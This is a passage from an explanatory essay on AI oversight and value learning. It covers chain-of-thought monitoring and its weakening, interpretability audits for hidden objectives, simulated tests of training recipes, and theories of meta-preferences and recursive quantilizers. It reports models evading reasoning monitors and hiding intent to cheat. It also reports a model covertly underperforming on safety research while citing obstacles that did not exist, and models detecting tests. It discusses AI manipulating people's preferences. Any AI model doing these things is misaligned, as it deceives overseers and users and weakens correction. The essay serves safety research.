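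Later reports give similar evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's discussion of the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz adds that monitors given both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies before release. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

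More information can even make a monitor worse. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of records. The written reasoning may have made suspicious actions look innocent by explaining them. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Other researchers have found cases where a monitor missed problems when it saw only the actions, but the reasoning revealed them. A developer therefore has to test each monitor with and without the chain of thought before assuming that the chain of thought helps.

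Design choices could remove much of the text. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more work between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody can read how their models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show it can monitor its models before passing the first limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

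### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Developers can at least avoid training models to write reassuring reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its early guidelines for that documentation include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, the programs that score the model's work during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

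Penalising bad intentions is risky because a grader can act only on the words that express them. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 of 100 tasks and admits it in 15 of them. Of the 85 transcripts with no admission, 5 involve a shortcut, or 6%. If the grader then deducts points for every admission, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and it earns the same reward either way. If training changes only the writing, and the model still takes 20 shortcuts but admits just one, then 19 of the 99 transcripts with no admission involve a shortcut, or 19%. The transcripts look much better, but the lack of an admission is now weaker evidence of good behaviour.

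In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers who don't reward or penalise a model's reasoning in training give up a chance to correct it, but they can still use it as evidence because the model hasn't been trained to make it look good.

OpenAI accidentally broke the rule in some of the training for its recent models, when graders read transcripts that included the chain of thought. The company investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. So limited grading of this kind does not necessarily ruin the evidence, though small effects are hard to measure and nobody knows how much grading would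 be too much.

The rule also creates a difficulty for people who want to train AIs on their steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that process supervision may require training the chain of thought, and that future research might show process supervision to be worth the loss of monitorability. The difficulty depends largely on which steps the judge rewards. A laboratory can reward an AI for the experiments it proposes and leave its private reasoning ungraded, as in the MONA experiments, where a judge scored the tests or rewritten applications the model submitted. If the laboratory rewards the reasoning, it can no longer treat that text as an independent check on the AI.

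### Examining the inside of a model

Researchers can also try to learn what a model is doing without relying on what it writes. As a model processes each word, it computes many numbers, called activations. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI expanded a system of classifiers that inspect these activations at every word or word fragment the model produces. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the classifiers pass potential concerns to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the whole system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Such classifiers can recognise the kinds of activity they have learned to detect, but may miss a kind of trouble that nobody has seen before.

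Marks and colleagues studied the harder task of finding an unknown aim in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and to conceal why it did so. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

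Four teams that didn't know about this aim tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. They combined ordinary questioning with searches of the data and with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into patterns that researchers can often label. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed.

The result is encouraging, and it supports giving auditors more access than customers have. But the researchers had created the aim by training the model on documents that described it, so the teams could find those documents in the data. An aim that arises by accident might not leave such obvious evidence. The sample is also small. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of finding such an aim, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty.

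That uncertainty affects how much confidence a clean audit justifies. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim and auditors never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden aim is about 1% if the auditors find 90% of hidden aims, and about 6.5% if they find 37%. Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that researchers didn't plant. The work on undetectable backdoors also shows that for some simple networks there can be no efficient test.

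Some of what happens inside a model may be easier to interpret because the model can express it. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) studied representations (internal patterns that stand for something) that a model can put into words. Finding these could help auditors notice a consideration that the chain of thought leaves out. But they would need another method to find influences that the model can't express.

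Neither line of research can yet certify that a model has no harmful aim, because auditors would have to know that they had understood everything relevant. But more auditors are getting the chance to examine models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether the models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. If that reasoning would not be detectable, a record showing no attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

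### Trusting a method for its record

Process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. This explains why people had good reason to trust their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the theory to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They discuss simulations so long and complicated that no human could follow every relevant step. In their view, scientists can still be justified in trusting the results if they have grounds for thinking that the simulation is reliable. They call this position computational reliabilism, and they list four sources of such grounds:

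- Verification and validation: scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result survives changes to the model's assumptions.
- Past use: they consider where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists assess the model and its results.

Durán later extended the position to medical AI and to algorithms more generally. In 2021, he and Karin Jongsma argued that making an algorithm transparent is not the way to justify trust in it. A program that explains an opaque algorithm may be opaque too, so a doctor would need a reason to trust the explanation. They also distinguish trusting a result from acting on it, since an accurate prediction that a treatment will add two months to a patient's life doesn't settle whether she should have it.

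The same argument applies to tools for examining a model's internals. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder needs evidence that its labels are right. One way to get that evidence is to plant a known aim in a model and see whether auditors find it, as Marks and colleagues did.

Critics of reliabilism have long pointed out that any single result can be classed as the output of many kinds of process. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 adults' scans and gets 980 right, then reads 20 children's scans and gets 12 right. It is right about 97% of the time overall, but only 60% with children. A doctor treating a child should use the lower figure, and she can do so because somebody recorded the patients' ages. If the AI is less accurate on scans with some feature that nobody recorded, she won't know that the overall figure is too high for those scans.

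A recent result at OpenAI shows how easily that could happen. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the researchers then built matched coding tasks and described them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the monitors didn't flag it.

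OpenAI has no evidence that Astra was being strategic. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests that the model may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly. Whatever the cause, Astra's record on capabilities work would have overstated its usefulness for safety work, the work Leike and Carlsmith hope to give to AIs. The researchers found this by comparing results, so a record can also reveal something that the written reasoning conceals, if somebody makes the right comparison.

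A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. In a November OpenAI study reported by Exame, six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In a sample of real coding work, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures count only what the models wrote, and they don't show that any model changed its behaviour as a result. But they show that many models can tell tests from ordinary use fairly often, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about ordinary use.

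Reliabilists can accept all this. They would reply that a process which behaves differently in tests is not reliable in the relevant sense, so nobody was justified in trusting it. That reply protects the theory, but the judge still has to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's four sources help less with a language model than with a weather simulation. Meteorologists can check the program against equations and its forecasts against the next day's rain. No equations define good advice, and for conceptual research nobody can compile a record of right and wrong answers.

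### Testing a training recipe in many worlds

A record normally comes from letting a system act, which is a poor way to learn about failures that nobody could recover from. Adam Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes collecting the record in simulation, and for the training recipe instead of the finished model. The recipe is the code that a developer writes to turn data into a trained and aligned model. Kalai presented the idea in a short talk, *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), which has no accompanying paper.

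Developers would create many artificial worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants. One world might be set on Mars, and in another the AI might play chess. They would then run the same recipe for producing an AI from the start in every world and observe how the resulting AI acted over a long period. A small program in each world would check whether the AI had failed, for instance by seizing control or by helping somebody kill everyone. This would make a vague principle such as "don't take over" precise enough to test. It would also let people watch long-term consequences that they could never allow in reality.

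If the worlds are independent draws from one distribution, and a recipe fails in a fraction p of that distribution, the chance that it gets through n worlds without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a recipe that fails in at least 1% of worlds, the chance of 300 clean runs is therefore at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. We can calculate this without understanding the recipe or the models it produces.

The 4.9% is the chance that a bad recipe passes, but the chance that a passing recipe is bad can be much higher. If nine recipes in ten fail in 1% of worlds and the tenth never fails, about 31% of those that pass are bad. Developers could also weaken the test by repeating it. If they try 20 bad recipes, each in 300 new worlds, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and they might then adopt it. A 1% failure rate is also high if the failure is a catastrophe, and getting the same assurance about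 a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

Every run trains a model from scratch, so nobody could afford 300 runs with models as large as today's largest. Smaller models would be cheaper, but Pachocki's results suggest that some safety properties get worse as models improve, and a recipe that works for small models may fail for large ones. Kalai acknowledges that the method needs to become much more efficient. He also says that the simulators could be too strict or too simple, and that developers would have to agree to use the method.

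The guarantee covers only new worlds drawn from the same distribution, so it applies to reality only if reality resembles such a draw. Kalai admits that developers would be trying to construct a distribution that makes this plausible. He thinks a broad range of worlds is still safer than a single careful simulation, because one simulation may be wrong in some way that matters, and a varied set is more likely to expose the problem.

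Varying the simulated worlds helps only with differences that the designers can produce. Real-world training data, for example, contains years of articles about how people test AIs, including descriptions of Kalai's proposal. A model trained on that data could learn things about its situation that no model in the simulated worlds could. Developers could add such articles to the simulations, but they would have to realise that the articles mattered, and 300 clean runs without them would not show this.

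## An AI that learns what people value, and preferences about how it should learn

A developer can write a program that checks whether an AI in one of Kalai's simulated worlds has killed everyone, but nobody knows how to write one that checks for everything people want. Many researchers therefore want AIs to learn people's values from what people do, write and say. People also care how an AI does this. They have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, including how somebody should learn, interpret or change them.

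### A smoker who wants to quit

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner discusses a smoker who wants to quit. Steiner says this could mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking, or that she has certain feelings about quitting and talks about it in certain ways. It could also mean that, if she were training a superhuman AI, she would change its code so that it didn't count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks these meanings share a pattern but no essence, and one can be true without the others. For example, somebody might talk about quitting every January and still refuse the pill.

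The third meaning is about interpretation. An AI that orders more cigarettes whenever the smoker runs out has learned one of her preferences correctly, but it treats that preference in a way she objects to.

People also have preferences about how literally others should take them. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A helper who hands over box A has done what Fred said, but Fred would rather have had box B, or at least a warning. But if he asks his bank to pay a particular account, he wants it to pay that account and no other. An AI has to learn which kind of help he wants in each situation, and his requests don't always make this clear.

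Other meta-preferences concern how a person's preferences change. If an AI gradually talks a woman out of her love of hiking because a person who stays at home is easier to please, she may end up satisfied and report no problem when asked, even though she would have objected beforehand. As with the contract signed under threat, she cares about the process as well as the outcome.

### When approval defines value

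Suppose 60 of 100 users approve of an AI's honest advice, and 90 would approve of a flattering but misleading version. If the AI treats approval as evidence of what is good for users, it can conclude that the extra 30 approvals are mistakes. It can't conclude this if it treats approval as the definition of what is good for them, so it would count misleading them as serving them better. In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner warns that if developers assume people can't be manipulated, an AI that thoroughly maximizes what people seem to want will be extremely manipulative.

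Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. Imagine 1,000 ratings, 50 of them from people the AI has misled. The theory that value is whatever people approve of fits all 1,000, while the theory that people's approval goes wrong when somebody misleads them fits only 950, with the other 50 counted as errors. If training favours the theory that fits best, it favours the wrong one. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, makes the same point about rewards. The most accurate model of where an AI's reward comes from is that somebody presses a button, but developers want the AI to treat the reward as a sign of something people care about.

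The 50 misled users did approve. Calling what happened to them manipulation implies that their approval doesn't show what they value. Steiner points out that people who object to manipulation are disowning some of their apparent preferences in this way.

A common mathematical model shows what happens when nobody does this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe "Boltzmann rationality", which assumes that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes slip. For two options, it says that

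P(buy) / P(don't buy) = exp(β × [U(buy) − U(don't buy)]),

where U is how much the person values each option and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If the smoker buys cigarettes on nine days out of ten and β is 1, the model infers that she values buying them by ln 9, or 2.2 units, more than not buying them. If her addiction gets worse and she buys them on 99 days out of 100, the figure rises to 4.6. The less control she has over her smoking, the more the model concludes that she likes it.

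If β is −1, meaning that she tends to pick what she values less, the model infers that she dislikes buying them by 2.2 units. Few people would take this seriously as a theory of human behaviour, but it fits her purchases equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such theories. An AI therefore needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to values, and people care which one it uses.

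### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was an early proposal to include such preferences in the definition of an AI's goal. It suggested that a powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI should then act where people's wishes agree. The definition ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

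Fred's diamond illustrates "knew more", and another example illustrates the people we wish we were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he hated less, as he hopes to one day, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

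The last two clauses are about the procedure itself. The AI first determines which of Fred's desires he would want it to include, and then what his extrapolated wishes recommend. The procedure can also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Yudkowsky compares this to an escape hatch, because an AI that followed fixed moral principles would have no way out if its programmers had chosen the wrong ones.

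Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to listen more readily to objections than to instructions, particularly from versions of people very different from those alive today. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, may be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He was unsure whether to build such rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better.

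Yudkowsky didn't recommend that people use the method. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the matter should end there, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and too fond of interfering.

Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objects mainly to the extrapolation. He says he wouldn't trust even his own, because each version of him could approve of the next and still lead to one that would appall him. He imagines making himself slightly more altruistic. The new Armstrong wants to go further and cares more about animals. Later versions see no reason to limit their concern to creatures with feelings, and then no reason to limit it to living things. The last one values everything, including rocks, and decides to destroy all life so that animals will stop eating each other and damaging the rocks.

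Steiner pictures this process as water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still recognisably human but a little more consistent. Or it may run all the way to the ocean, where very different people would all end up, with little left of what made them distinctive. He is not sure the picture is right, because people's values can also change in jumps, for instance after reading a textbook.

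### Combining the preferences people already have

Armstrong's own proposal stays closer to the lake. It aims to combine the preferences one person has at one time into a utility function, a rule that gives every possible situation a score. He chose this form because an AI that improves itself is more likely to keep a utility function unchanged than a less orderly set of goals. The method works roughly as follows:

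1. Find the person's partial preferences. These are comparisons in her own mental models between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Each has a weight that represents its strength.
2. Fill the gaps with brief hypothetical questions. They have to be brief because a long conversation could create preferences she didn't have.
3. Extend each preference to new situations and add them up according to their weights.
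4. Let her meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern.
5. Let her preferences about the method itself, such as a liking for simple principles, change how the other steps work.

Suppose the smoker's craving has a weight of 5 and her wish to stay healthy a weight of 3. If the weights are simply added up, smoking comes out ahead. A strong meta-preference against the craving might halve its weight to 2.5, so that her wish to stay healthy outweighs it, while a weaker one might reduce it only to 4, which still leaves smoking ahead. Armstrong wants both results to be possible, because a vague wish to live by some formal standard shouldn't automatically override a deep love for a particular person.

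Armstrong admits that any AI would only approximate this calculation, but he expects even a rough version to avoid obvious disasters. For example, an AI that considered ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful would also find many strong preferences against total loneliness. One reader wanted there to be positive conscious experiences but couldn't tell which physical systems have them, and he asked how the method would extend that wish. Armstrong said he would deal with this when working out what the person's concepts refer to, and agreed that existing machine learning can't do that.

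The method covers only one person. *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a short essay by Armstrong, treats extending it to the rest of humanity as a separate step. The obvious way to do this is to add up everyone's utility functions, adjusted for how intensely each person cares. But many people have preferences about how others live, including which religion they follow, and it isn't clear that these preferences should count.

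Armstrong also suggested that if people were confident the resulting utility function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly nudge a person's preferences towards it. He explained that this would compensate for people's tendency to rebel when a machine tells them what they truly want. A reader replied that it would be better to let people rebel and change the result, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. The reader's answer fits the method better, because most people have a meta-preference against secret manipulation, which the fourth step is supposed to take into account.

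Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, worries that Armstrong's method would fix people's values too early. The method uses each person's meta-preferences to settle their final values, and many people have terrible meta-preferences. Different people's meta-preferences also lead to different conclusions, which can't all be right if there are moral truths that hold for everyone. He would prefer to wait until people understand how to do philosophy well, and hopes the answer will then be as widely accepted as the methods of mathematics and science. If that takes too long, he thinks the world needs enough coordination to keep competition between AI developers from forcing the decision.

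Armstrong replied that he would give less weight to terrible meta-preferences and more to the person's ordinary preferences. He also doubts that everyone must share one set of moral truths. But he expects human values to become fixed soon anyway, and would rather combine them deliberately than let them drift until they settle. His objection to Yudkowsky favors less extrapolation, while Wei Dai's objection to him favors more. The further an AI extrapolates, the more likely it is to end up somewhere today's people would hate, but if it stops early it may preserve their mistakes.

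### Are there true values to find?

Steiner rejects the idea that learning a person's values means measuring something already inside them, although both proposals can sound that way. People are physical systems, and anyone who infers a person's values has to decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when she says different things on different days, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. Different choices give different answers, and no fact about her brain determines which is correct. In *Goodhart*, the last essay in a series on Goodhart's law, Steiner concludes that researchers should work out how an AI can learn values without assuming that anyone has a single set of true ones.

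Steiner can still say when an AI is doing badly. It might model people in a way they object to, settle disagreements between its models in a way they dislike, or change the world so much that the idea of a human preference stops making sense. One reader thought Steiner had shown only that good descriptions of people's values are hard to find, not that none exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly arguing against the habit of assuming there is a true standard and grading an AI against it.

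In his research agenda, Steiner sketches a procedure where an AI builds a huge number of models of the world, each with its own account of what a person values. The AI scores the models by a set of rules, learns the person's higher-order preferences from the best ones, adjusts the rules slightly to respect those preferences, and repeats the process. In the smoker's case, a model that treats cigarettes as something she truly wants may at first score well because it predicts her purchases. After a few rounds, a model that treats them as an addiction should score better. Steiner says that nobody currently knows how to do several of the steps, including changing the rules to reflect a person's higher-order preferences.

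Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, and that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. An assistant would then avoid manipulating the smoker because a good assistant doesn't manipulate people, whether or not she would approve afterwards. This gives a clear answer in her case, but people also disagree about what makes a good assistant and who should have a say.

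Steiner adds that developers can't leave meta-preferences to one component of an AI, because people can have preferences about how the whole system works. Demski's proposal takes this idea furthest.

### Learning when nothing is fully reliable

Demski calls his goal "learning normativity", meaning learning correct behaviour when nobody can supply a perfect definition or example of it. His main example is a child learning a language. Nearly every child succeeds, despite hearing mistakes as well as correct speech and having to tell them apart. Linguists can't state all the rules of English, and no collection of texts defines them. People's judgements don't quite define them either, since a speaker may make an error and later recognise it. Each of these sources is useful, but none is the final authority on correct English.

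Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with two colleagues, doubts that there is one correct way to use language. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and neither group's English is closer to an ideal. That weakens the example, but the problem of learning from unreliable sources remains.

The first of Demski's two main conclusions is that no feedback is perfect. A learning system should allow people to be unsure of their own judgements, and should be able to reinterpret feedback it has already received. If a user marks 400 answers as "good", and it later turns out that she was pressing the button to close a window, the system should revise what it learned from all 400.

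The second is that there is no perfect loss function (the formula that scores a system's mistakes during training). Developers who can't write down what people value can have an AI learn it. They then need a formula for learning values, and if they can't write that down correctly either, the AI can learn how to learn them. Each step helps but leaves a new formula to get right. Demski wants a system that learns at every level at once. People can't give useful feedback at infinitely many levels, so what the system learns at one level should affect the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is a reasonable starting point at almost every level.

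Wentworth suggested the more direct route of building in the assumption that people are trying to communicate. In the word game Codenames, a player who gives the clue "blue" might mean "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water". The first pair is more likely, because "weather" would have been a better clue for the second. An AI could interpret everything people tell it, perhaps even its own source code, the same way. Demski agreed that an AI must learn to understand communication this way, but he didn't want developers to fix one model of communication at the start, in case the AI could never get beyond it.

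### Feedback on how a system thinks

People can't teach an AI everything they want to by rating its answers. Demski therefore adds process-level feedback, in which people judge a way of thinking as good or bad separately from the answers it produces. A person could tell an AI to stop reasoning as if her approval determined what she values, even though that reasoning predicts her ratings perfectly.

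To give such feedback, she has to know how the AI is thinking, and its written reasoning may not show her. Demski says he is trying to design the system people would want if they had magical tools for seeing inside an AI. He thinks that even with such tools, nobody yet knows how a system should learn from what people told it.

The difficulty shows up in Bayesian learners, which spread their belief over many hypotheses and revise it by Bayes' rule. Some hypotheses might be malign, meaning that they predict well for now but would steer the system towards aims of their own. Suppose hypotheses A and B are closely related, for instance because they are computer programs that begin with the same code. A has a probability of 20%, B has 10%, and all the others together have 70%. Somebody examines A, finds that it is malign and strikes it out. The rest must again add up to 100%, so B rises to

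10 / (10 + 70) = 12.5%.

B has gained, although its close relation to a malign hypothesis should have made it more suspect. The person could examine B and strike it out too, but she can't do this for millions of hypotheses.

One solution is to give the learner a theory of how malign hypotheses resemble each other. If the theory implies that three quarters of the hypotheses similar to A are also malign, B should keep only a quarter of its weight. B's probability then falls to 2.5 / (2.5 + 70), or about 3.4%.

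Somebody still has to judge the theory, because it is itself a second-level hypothesis about which first-level hypotheses to trust. Demski sees no reason to think that second-level hypotheses are malign less often than first-level ones. A malign one could lead the system to reject benign hypotheses and keep dangerous ones, and if the system accepts feedback only about the first level, nobody can correct it. The same problem would arise with a third level, or with any other top level that people can't criticise.

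Demski therefore asks for feedback on the whole process, including the part that interprets the feedback. A reader thought this might not be very hard to build, since the system could log its thoughts and one component could read the log and modify the system, sometimes including itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take many years, but said it is awkward because, if hypotheses make claims about which hypotheses are good, the system's trust in one may depend on its existing trust in that same one. A single observation can then change the system's trust in hypotheses that made no prediction about it, by changing its trust in others that supported or opposed them. The usual rules of probability don't cover this kind of update.

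### Quantilizers that choose quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at such a system uses quantilizers. A quantilizer needs a way of scoring options, a range of options that are usually safe, such as things a person might do, and a fraction p. It draws options at random from the safe range, keeps the best-scoring fraction p, and picks one of those at random. If the chance of a catastrophe in the safe range is c, the chance after this selection is at most

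c / p.

If one option in a million is catastrophic and p is 1%, the risk of choosing a catastrophic option is at most one in 10,000. A smaller p gives more weight to the scores but allows a higher risk.

A quantilizer might pick at random from the 100 best-scoring plans out of 10,000. With the earlier judge, who makes rare but huge errors, it picks a plan in her blind spot only about one time in ten. Its choice is worth about 1.7 on average, while the top-scoring plan is worth nothing.

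But somebody still has to supply the scores, the safe range and p. Demski's recursive version learns all three. It works with packages, each containing a way of scoring packages, a range of safe packages, a value of p and an answer for the user. The system draws three packages and takes the scoring from the first, the safe range from the second and p from the third. It then uses these to select a new package, which can help select others in the next round.

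After enough rounds, the mix of packages may stop changing. Demski calls such a mix stationary, and the system can then take its answer from any package in it. Since further rounds would make no difference, he hoped that feedback on the packages would count as feedback on every level at once. But many stationary mixes would be useless or dangerous, so the system also has to learn which starting mixes lead to good ones. Running the rounds takes a lot of computing because each package has three parents, so ten rounds require 3¹⁰, or 59,049, starting packages for a single final one.

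Demski concedes two main failures. First, the system can't reinterpret feedback. Somebody has to translate each piece of feedback into a change in the system's beliefs about packages, and the translation is then fixed. If the system later learned why the user had pressed "good" 400 times, it couldn't revise what it had learned from those ratings.

Second, a malign starting package could select innocent-looking successors with subtle flaws and then disappear from the mix, so somebody who examined the final packages would never see it. Similarly, the damage from Thompson's compiler remained after he deleted the malicious source code. People could search the starting packages directly and remove the malign ones, but nothing selected those packages, so the system would learn nothing from a removal about what else to distrust. The starting packages therefore bring back the problem of the unexamined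 top level.

The only solution Demski saw was to have the system form beliefs directly about stationary mixes, without starting anywhere else. Feedback against a malign package would then apply wherever the package occurs, and to whatever would select it. But he didn't know how to find those mixes without running the possibly malign packages that lead to them.

### How much of this is necessary?

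Shah, who debated Turner about AIs that aim for high evaluations, was not convinced that a system needs to learn at all levels. He thinks people often judge badly in the abstract because they overlook things that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, somebody might approve of the rule "always respect what people say they want" and remember only afterwards that her grandfather says he wants to drive at night. If an AI applied her abstract judgements widely, it could spread her mistakes.

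Steiner has a similar worry about Armstrong's method. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he writes that people often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous to carry out. If he doesn't trust an AI, more steps of such reasoning make him trust it less.

Demski accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, which is why he wants lessons to carry over between them. He also says that people don't have to sort their comments by level, so someone with an insight about how to handle uncertainty over values could just tell the system. This makes the task easier for people, but doesn't fully answer Shah. Bad lessons would also carry over, and the system would have to notice when a person's abstract rule conflicts with her judgements about particular cases and work out which to believe.

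Shah also suggested that an imperfect method of interpreting feedback might be good enough. If an AI has a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful and to accept correction, people can fix much of the rest as they go along. He suspects that Boltzmann rationality has worked well in practice mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. He also thinks people need to give feedback while the system is running, whereas Demski's idealised procedure takes it all at the start.

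Demski leaves open whether learning 99% of what people mean would be enough for safety, and says he is describing a more ambitious goal. He also argues that if people could name any way another method was better, they could tell his system, and it would take that into account, so they should never expect another method to do better. Shah liked this aim more, because it requires only the best that people's limited reasoning allows. But the recursive quantilizer doesn't achieve it, since people can't get it to reinterpret their earlier feedback even if they explain exactly what went wrong.

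The disagreement matters more if people won't be able to correct an AI after it makes a mistake. If an assistant stops ordering cigarettes when the smoker tells it to, it needs only a rough idea of her wishes. An AI that permanently settles what humanity values would need a much more accurate idea of those values.

### Where the regress stops

If the smoker's preference about her craving counts, her preference about that preference might count too. For instance, she may want to quit only because her family keeps nagging her, and she may resent their influence. Does this series of preferences have to end in something that people simply accept?

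Any system has to start with some procedure. Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", since an AI needs a working way of finding out what people want before it can ask them for a better one. He hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, but allowed that they might not. Jérémy likewise argues that a system that accepts feedback on itself stops the regress, but that its conclusions depend heavily on its initial beliefs.

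For example, suppose somebody forms her moral views partly from general principles and partly from intuitions about particular cases, and gives principles 60% of the weight. An AI revises the weights in rounds, multiplying each approach's weight by the support it has. Each approach supports only itself, so its support equals its own weight. After four rounds, principles have more than 99% of the weight. If they start with 40% instead, they end with less than 1%. Both results are stable, and she would approve of her final weights in either case, so her approval doesn't help to choose between them.

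Armstrong noticed a related problem, which is that a preference about one's own preferences can strengthen or undermine itself. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a method that favours simple preferences would strengthen it. "I want my values to be complex" is also simple, and could undermine itself. He avoids this by having each meta-preference apply only to preferences below it, and by starting with a standard method of combining preferences even if some of them oppose it. He chose that method himself, so a person who disagrees with it can influence the result only as far as the method allows.

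Steiner thinks people can want an AI to reason about them in a certain way without any deeper justification. He accepts that this standard is circular, because an AI would use its model of people to learn how they want it to model them. The smoker can ask an AI to treat her craving as an addiction without first having a theory of true preferences.

So something has to be accepted at the start, but it doesn't have to be permanent. A child doesn't choose her first language or moral ideas, but she can grow up to criticise both, using what she was taught. An AI's starting point could be open to revision in the same way if people can still correct how it interprets their corrections. Its developers can't justify that starting point just by saying a good process produced it, because someone could then ask what made the process good. Armstrong would also test his method in complicated toy worlds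 to see whether the results match what people expected. If they don't, somebody still has to decide whether the method or the expectation was wrong.

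## An AI's answer to a moral question

A surgeon tests new heart valves on pigs before anyone implants them in patients. She thinks the tests are justified, and she asks an AI whether they are. The AI answers that they are wrong. It grants that the tests save lives, but argues that a pig's suffering matters as much as equal human suffering, that nobody would accept the same tests on humans with a pig's mental abilities, and that a difference in species alone can't justify treating the two differently. She finds no mistake in the argument but still rejects its conclusion.

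She can check some of the answer. Biologists can tell her what pigs probably feel, and engineers can tell her how well other tests predict a valve's failure. But she and the AI could agree on every such fact and still disagree about the pig tests. The formula for a passed review depends on the share of bad answers that would get past her, and nobody can measure that share without agreement on which moral answers are bad. Should it matter to her, then, that an AI wrote this answer?

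### Experiments with and without a label

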